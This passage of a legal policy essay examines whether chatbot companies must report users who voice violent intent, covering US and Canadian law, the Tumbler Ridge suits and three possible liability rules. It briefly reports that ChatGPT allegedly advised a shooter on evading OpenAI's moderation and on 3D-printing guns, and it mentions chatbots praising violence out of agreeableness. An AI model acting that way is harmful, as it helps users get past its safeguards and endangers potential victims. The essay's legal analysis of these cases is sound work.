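The Stored Communications Act restricts what American communications providers can give the government. Its emergency exception permits disclosure when a provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury "requires disclosure without delay". Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, found no US law, including that Act, that obliges a provider to report a credible threat. The exception may explain the word "imminent" in OpenAI's test. It clearly covers a man on his way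 to his manager's office with a knife, and less clearly covers one who has a knife but has set no date for an attack. In the second case, a company could argue that it shouldn't delay because it doesn't know when he will act.

The Act may not apply to chatbots. Even if it does, it lets the recipient of a message consent to its disclosure, and someone who writes to ChatGPT is arguably writing to OpenAI. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who is handling the federal Tumbler Ridge suits, found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT or that the company cannot consent to disclosure, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). She was deciding whether to keep chat logs secret, so her finding doesn't settle either question. If other courts agree with her, companies will have more freedom to refer worrying cases that are not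 yet emergencies, subject to other privacy laws and their own promises to users.

Canada's privacy law has a similar emergency exception, but it requires the company to tell the user about the disclosure in writing without delay, even if the user may be planning an attack. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation lets companies use personal data to protect someone's life, and the Digital Services Act requires reports. Legislators wrote that duty for services that store what users post or upload, and it is uncertain whether it covers a private chat with a chatbot.

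The two American companion laws deal with suicide. California's law requires operators to have a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, as Nepal and colleagues note. It also lets people injured by a violation sue. New York's law requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help. Neither law mentions users who want to hurt someone else, so an app could comply with both and still have no protocol for the man who plans to stab his manager.

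Texas has prohibited AI systems that encourage self-harm or violence, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. The ban applies to systems intentionally designed or deployed for that purpose. It would be unlikely to cover a chatbot that praises a killing because its training made it too agreeable, and it does not require anyone to report users who disclose violent intentions.

Bill C-34, Canada's main response since Tumbler Ridge, covers harm to others. Under section 51 of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a chatbot must "immediately interrupt" the conversation if a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure another person. It must also direct the user to a suitable crisis service with immediate access to a human being. Suicidal thoughts alone trigger this duty, but for violence the user has to express an intention.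 That would exclude most novelists and the father with unwanted thoughts of stabbing his baby. However, few such crisis services exist for violence.

The bill would also require companies to reduce the risk that their chatbots encourage killing or serious injury. It defines a chatbot by its ability to simulate a lasting human-like relationship, so it could apply to ChatGPT as well as Replika. But its chatbot duties do not include reporting users to the police. British Columbia had asked for that requirement, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, criticised the bill for omitting it, according to Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

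A reporting duty could still come later without another bill. Section 52 requires chatbot companies to take whatever measures future regulations set for users who express violent intentions, which could arguably include calling the police. Geist told a parliamentary committee on 1 December that the bill leaves 50 key decisions for later, 19 to the cabinet and 31 to a regulator that does not yet exist (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026).

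Van Dort proposes a different law, modelled on American rules about child abuse material. Companies that learn of such material must report it to a national tipline, but they have no duty to search for it. Large companies can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure to report. Under her version, companies would send seriously threatening content flagged by their algorithms to a tipline, where experts would decide what the police need to see. If there were about 100,000 false flags, as in the screening example, the tipline would need a great many experts. The proposal would be more practical if companies had to report a threat only after one of their own reviewers had confirmed it.

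### What victims' families argue in court

OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that, by September, people had already filed more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. In June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe without warning users of its dangers.

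"Failure to warn" has two meanings in these cases. In the *Tarasoff* sense, a company fails to warn a victim or the police about a user. In product liability, a company fails to warn users about a risk of its product, such as the risk that a chatbot will agree with their delusions. A company could lose on the product claim without having a duty to call the police.

Families often plead both strict product liability and negligence. McGuireWoods (2025), a law firm, describes a suicide case in which the plaintiffs brought both claims against OpenAI. Under strict liability, they argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and that OpenAI could have built a safer version that ended conversations about self-harm. Only the negligence claim requires them to prove that the company was careless, and for that they point to how much OpenAI's systems had recorded about the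 user's suicidal thoughts. In a case about violence, the equivalent design claim would be that the chatbot agreed too readily with a user who wanted to kill someone.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), in another self-harm case, adds a claim of negligent undertaking. Someone who voluntarily takes on a safety task may be liable for doing it carelessly, usually if this increased the danger or others relied on it. In a violence case, the claim would be that OpenAI chose to look for dangerous users and then mishandled what it found. The claim could succeed without a special relationship, but this kind of liability also gives companies a reason not to start looking.

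The Tumbler Ridge families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. Aiding and abetting is usually harder to prove. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled that Twitter had not aided an Islamic State attack simply by letting the group's supporters use its service. The families would need to show that OpenAI helped the shooter more directly. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on avoiding OpenAI's moderation and on 3D-printing guns.

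OpenAI's first defence was that the cases should be heard in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*. Moving them there would probably also reduce any award, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. OpenAI argued that the province's interest in the case far outweighed California's. That became harder to argue in October, when the province itself sued OpenAI in San Francisco.

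In a motion that became public with fewer redactions on 7 December, OpenAI also denied having a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn". It said ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. After she complained about a newer, more cautious model, her use fell by over 90%. These figures help OpenAI against the claim that its chatbot encouraged her, but they may weaken its position on the duty to warn, since a company might be expected to notice a user whose prompts were refused so often.

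Law360 reports that OpenAI also denies it had a duty to give a warning that could have prevented the Florida State University shooting. OpenAI has raised a free speech defence under the First Amendment in that case, and a victim's widow argues that it doesn't apply, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The free speech defence is more relevant to what ChatGPT wrote than to OpenAI's failure to call the police.

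The rulings reported so far do not settle whether the law imposes a duty to warn. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and allowed product liability claims about the app's design. On 13 April 2026 a judge in California let Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate continue its federal suit alongside the state case brought by his mother's estate, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. That decision was procedural, but according to the Daily Journal, the judge noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that these may differ between self-harm and harm to others. A company that knew its chatbot could endanger suicidal users might therefore argue that it did not know users might harm others.

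### Three possible rules

Legislators and courts could impose no duty, a duty to report once a human reviewer knows of a credible threat, or a duty to look for such threats. The screening example shows how each option would affect a company's legal risk. Suppose the app's reviewers refer eight of the 10 future attackers to the police and wrongly dismiss one, and the software misses the tenth. If the company had no reviewers, it would refer nobody.

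| Rule | Attacks that could lead to liability without reviewers | With reviewers | What the rule encourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 0 | 0 | Whatever protects the company's reputation |
| Duty once a reviewer knows | 0 | About 1 | Careful handling of what reviewers read, or having no reviewers |
| Duty to look | 10 | About 2, if the company was careless | Wide scanning and many reports |

Without a legal duty to warn, companies can still refer users to the police, as OpenAI does. But a company whose small app gets little press attention has little reason to pay for reviewers, and if it ignores a clear threat, the people its users harm have no claim against it.

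A duty based on a reviewer's knowledge does not require scanning, and it applies where the case for acting is strongest. Its weakness, as the table shows, is that the company can reduce the number of attacks for which it risks liability from one to none by dismissing its reviewers. Eight attackers whom it would have referred then go unreported. Fortune (2026) and Lior both warn of this incentive to dismiss reviewers.

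Experience with child abuse material suggests that some companies would look for threats anyway. OpenAI makes many reports of child exploitation, although American law does not require it to search. But in 2023 Facebook made more than 17 million such reports and Apple made 267, largely because Apple searched much less. Software can also recognise a known abuse image much more easily than a murder plan, so searching for threats is more expensive and less effective.

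Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the facts, as an excuse. That would help against a company that closed its review team after a lawsuit. It would help less against an app that never had a review team, because wilful blindness usually requires that someone had a specific suspicion and chose not to check it.

A duty to look for threats would remove companies' incentive to stay ignorant of them, but it would also require companies to scan private conversations. In the example, the company would refer about 1,000 harmless users along with the eight attackers, and fear of liability would probably push the number higher. In the United States, such a duty could also make prosecutions harder. Courts may treat a company that searches on government orders as an agent of the government, and they can exclude evidence from a search that violated the Fourth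 Amendment.

The most workable rule would require companies to report threats that a reviewer judges credible, and would add a limited duty to have reviewers, scaled to the company's size and what it sells. A rule based only on what reviewers know would have required nothing of Luka in December 2021 because, as far as the court heard, nobody there had read what Chail wrote. A company that markets an intimate companion to millions of people should have to hire someone who can read the worst conversations. The law should also protect reviewers' honest mistakes, whether they report a harmless user or fail to report a dangerous one, so that calling the police is not always the safest choice for the company.
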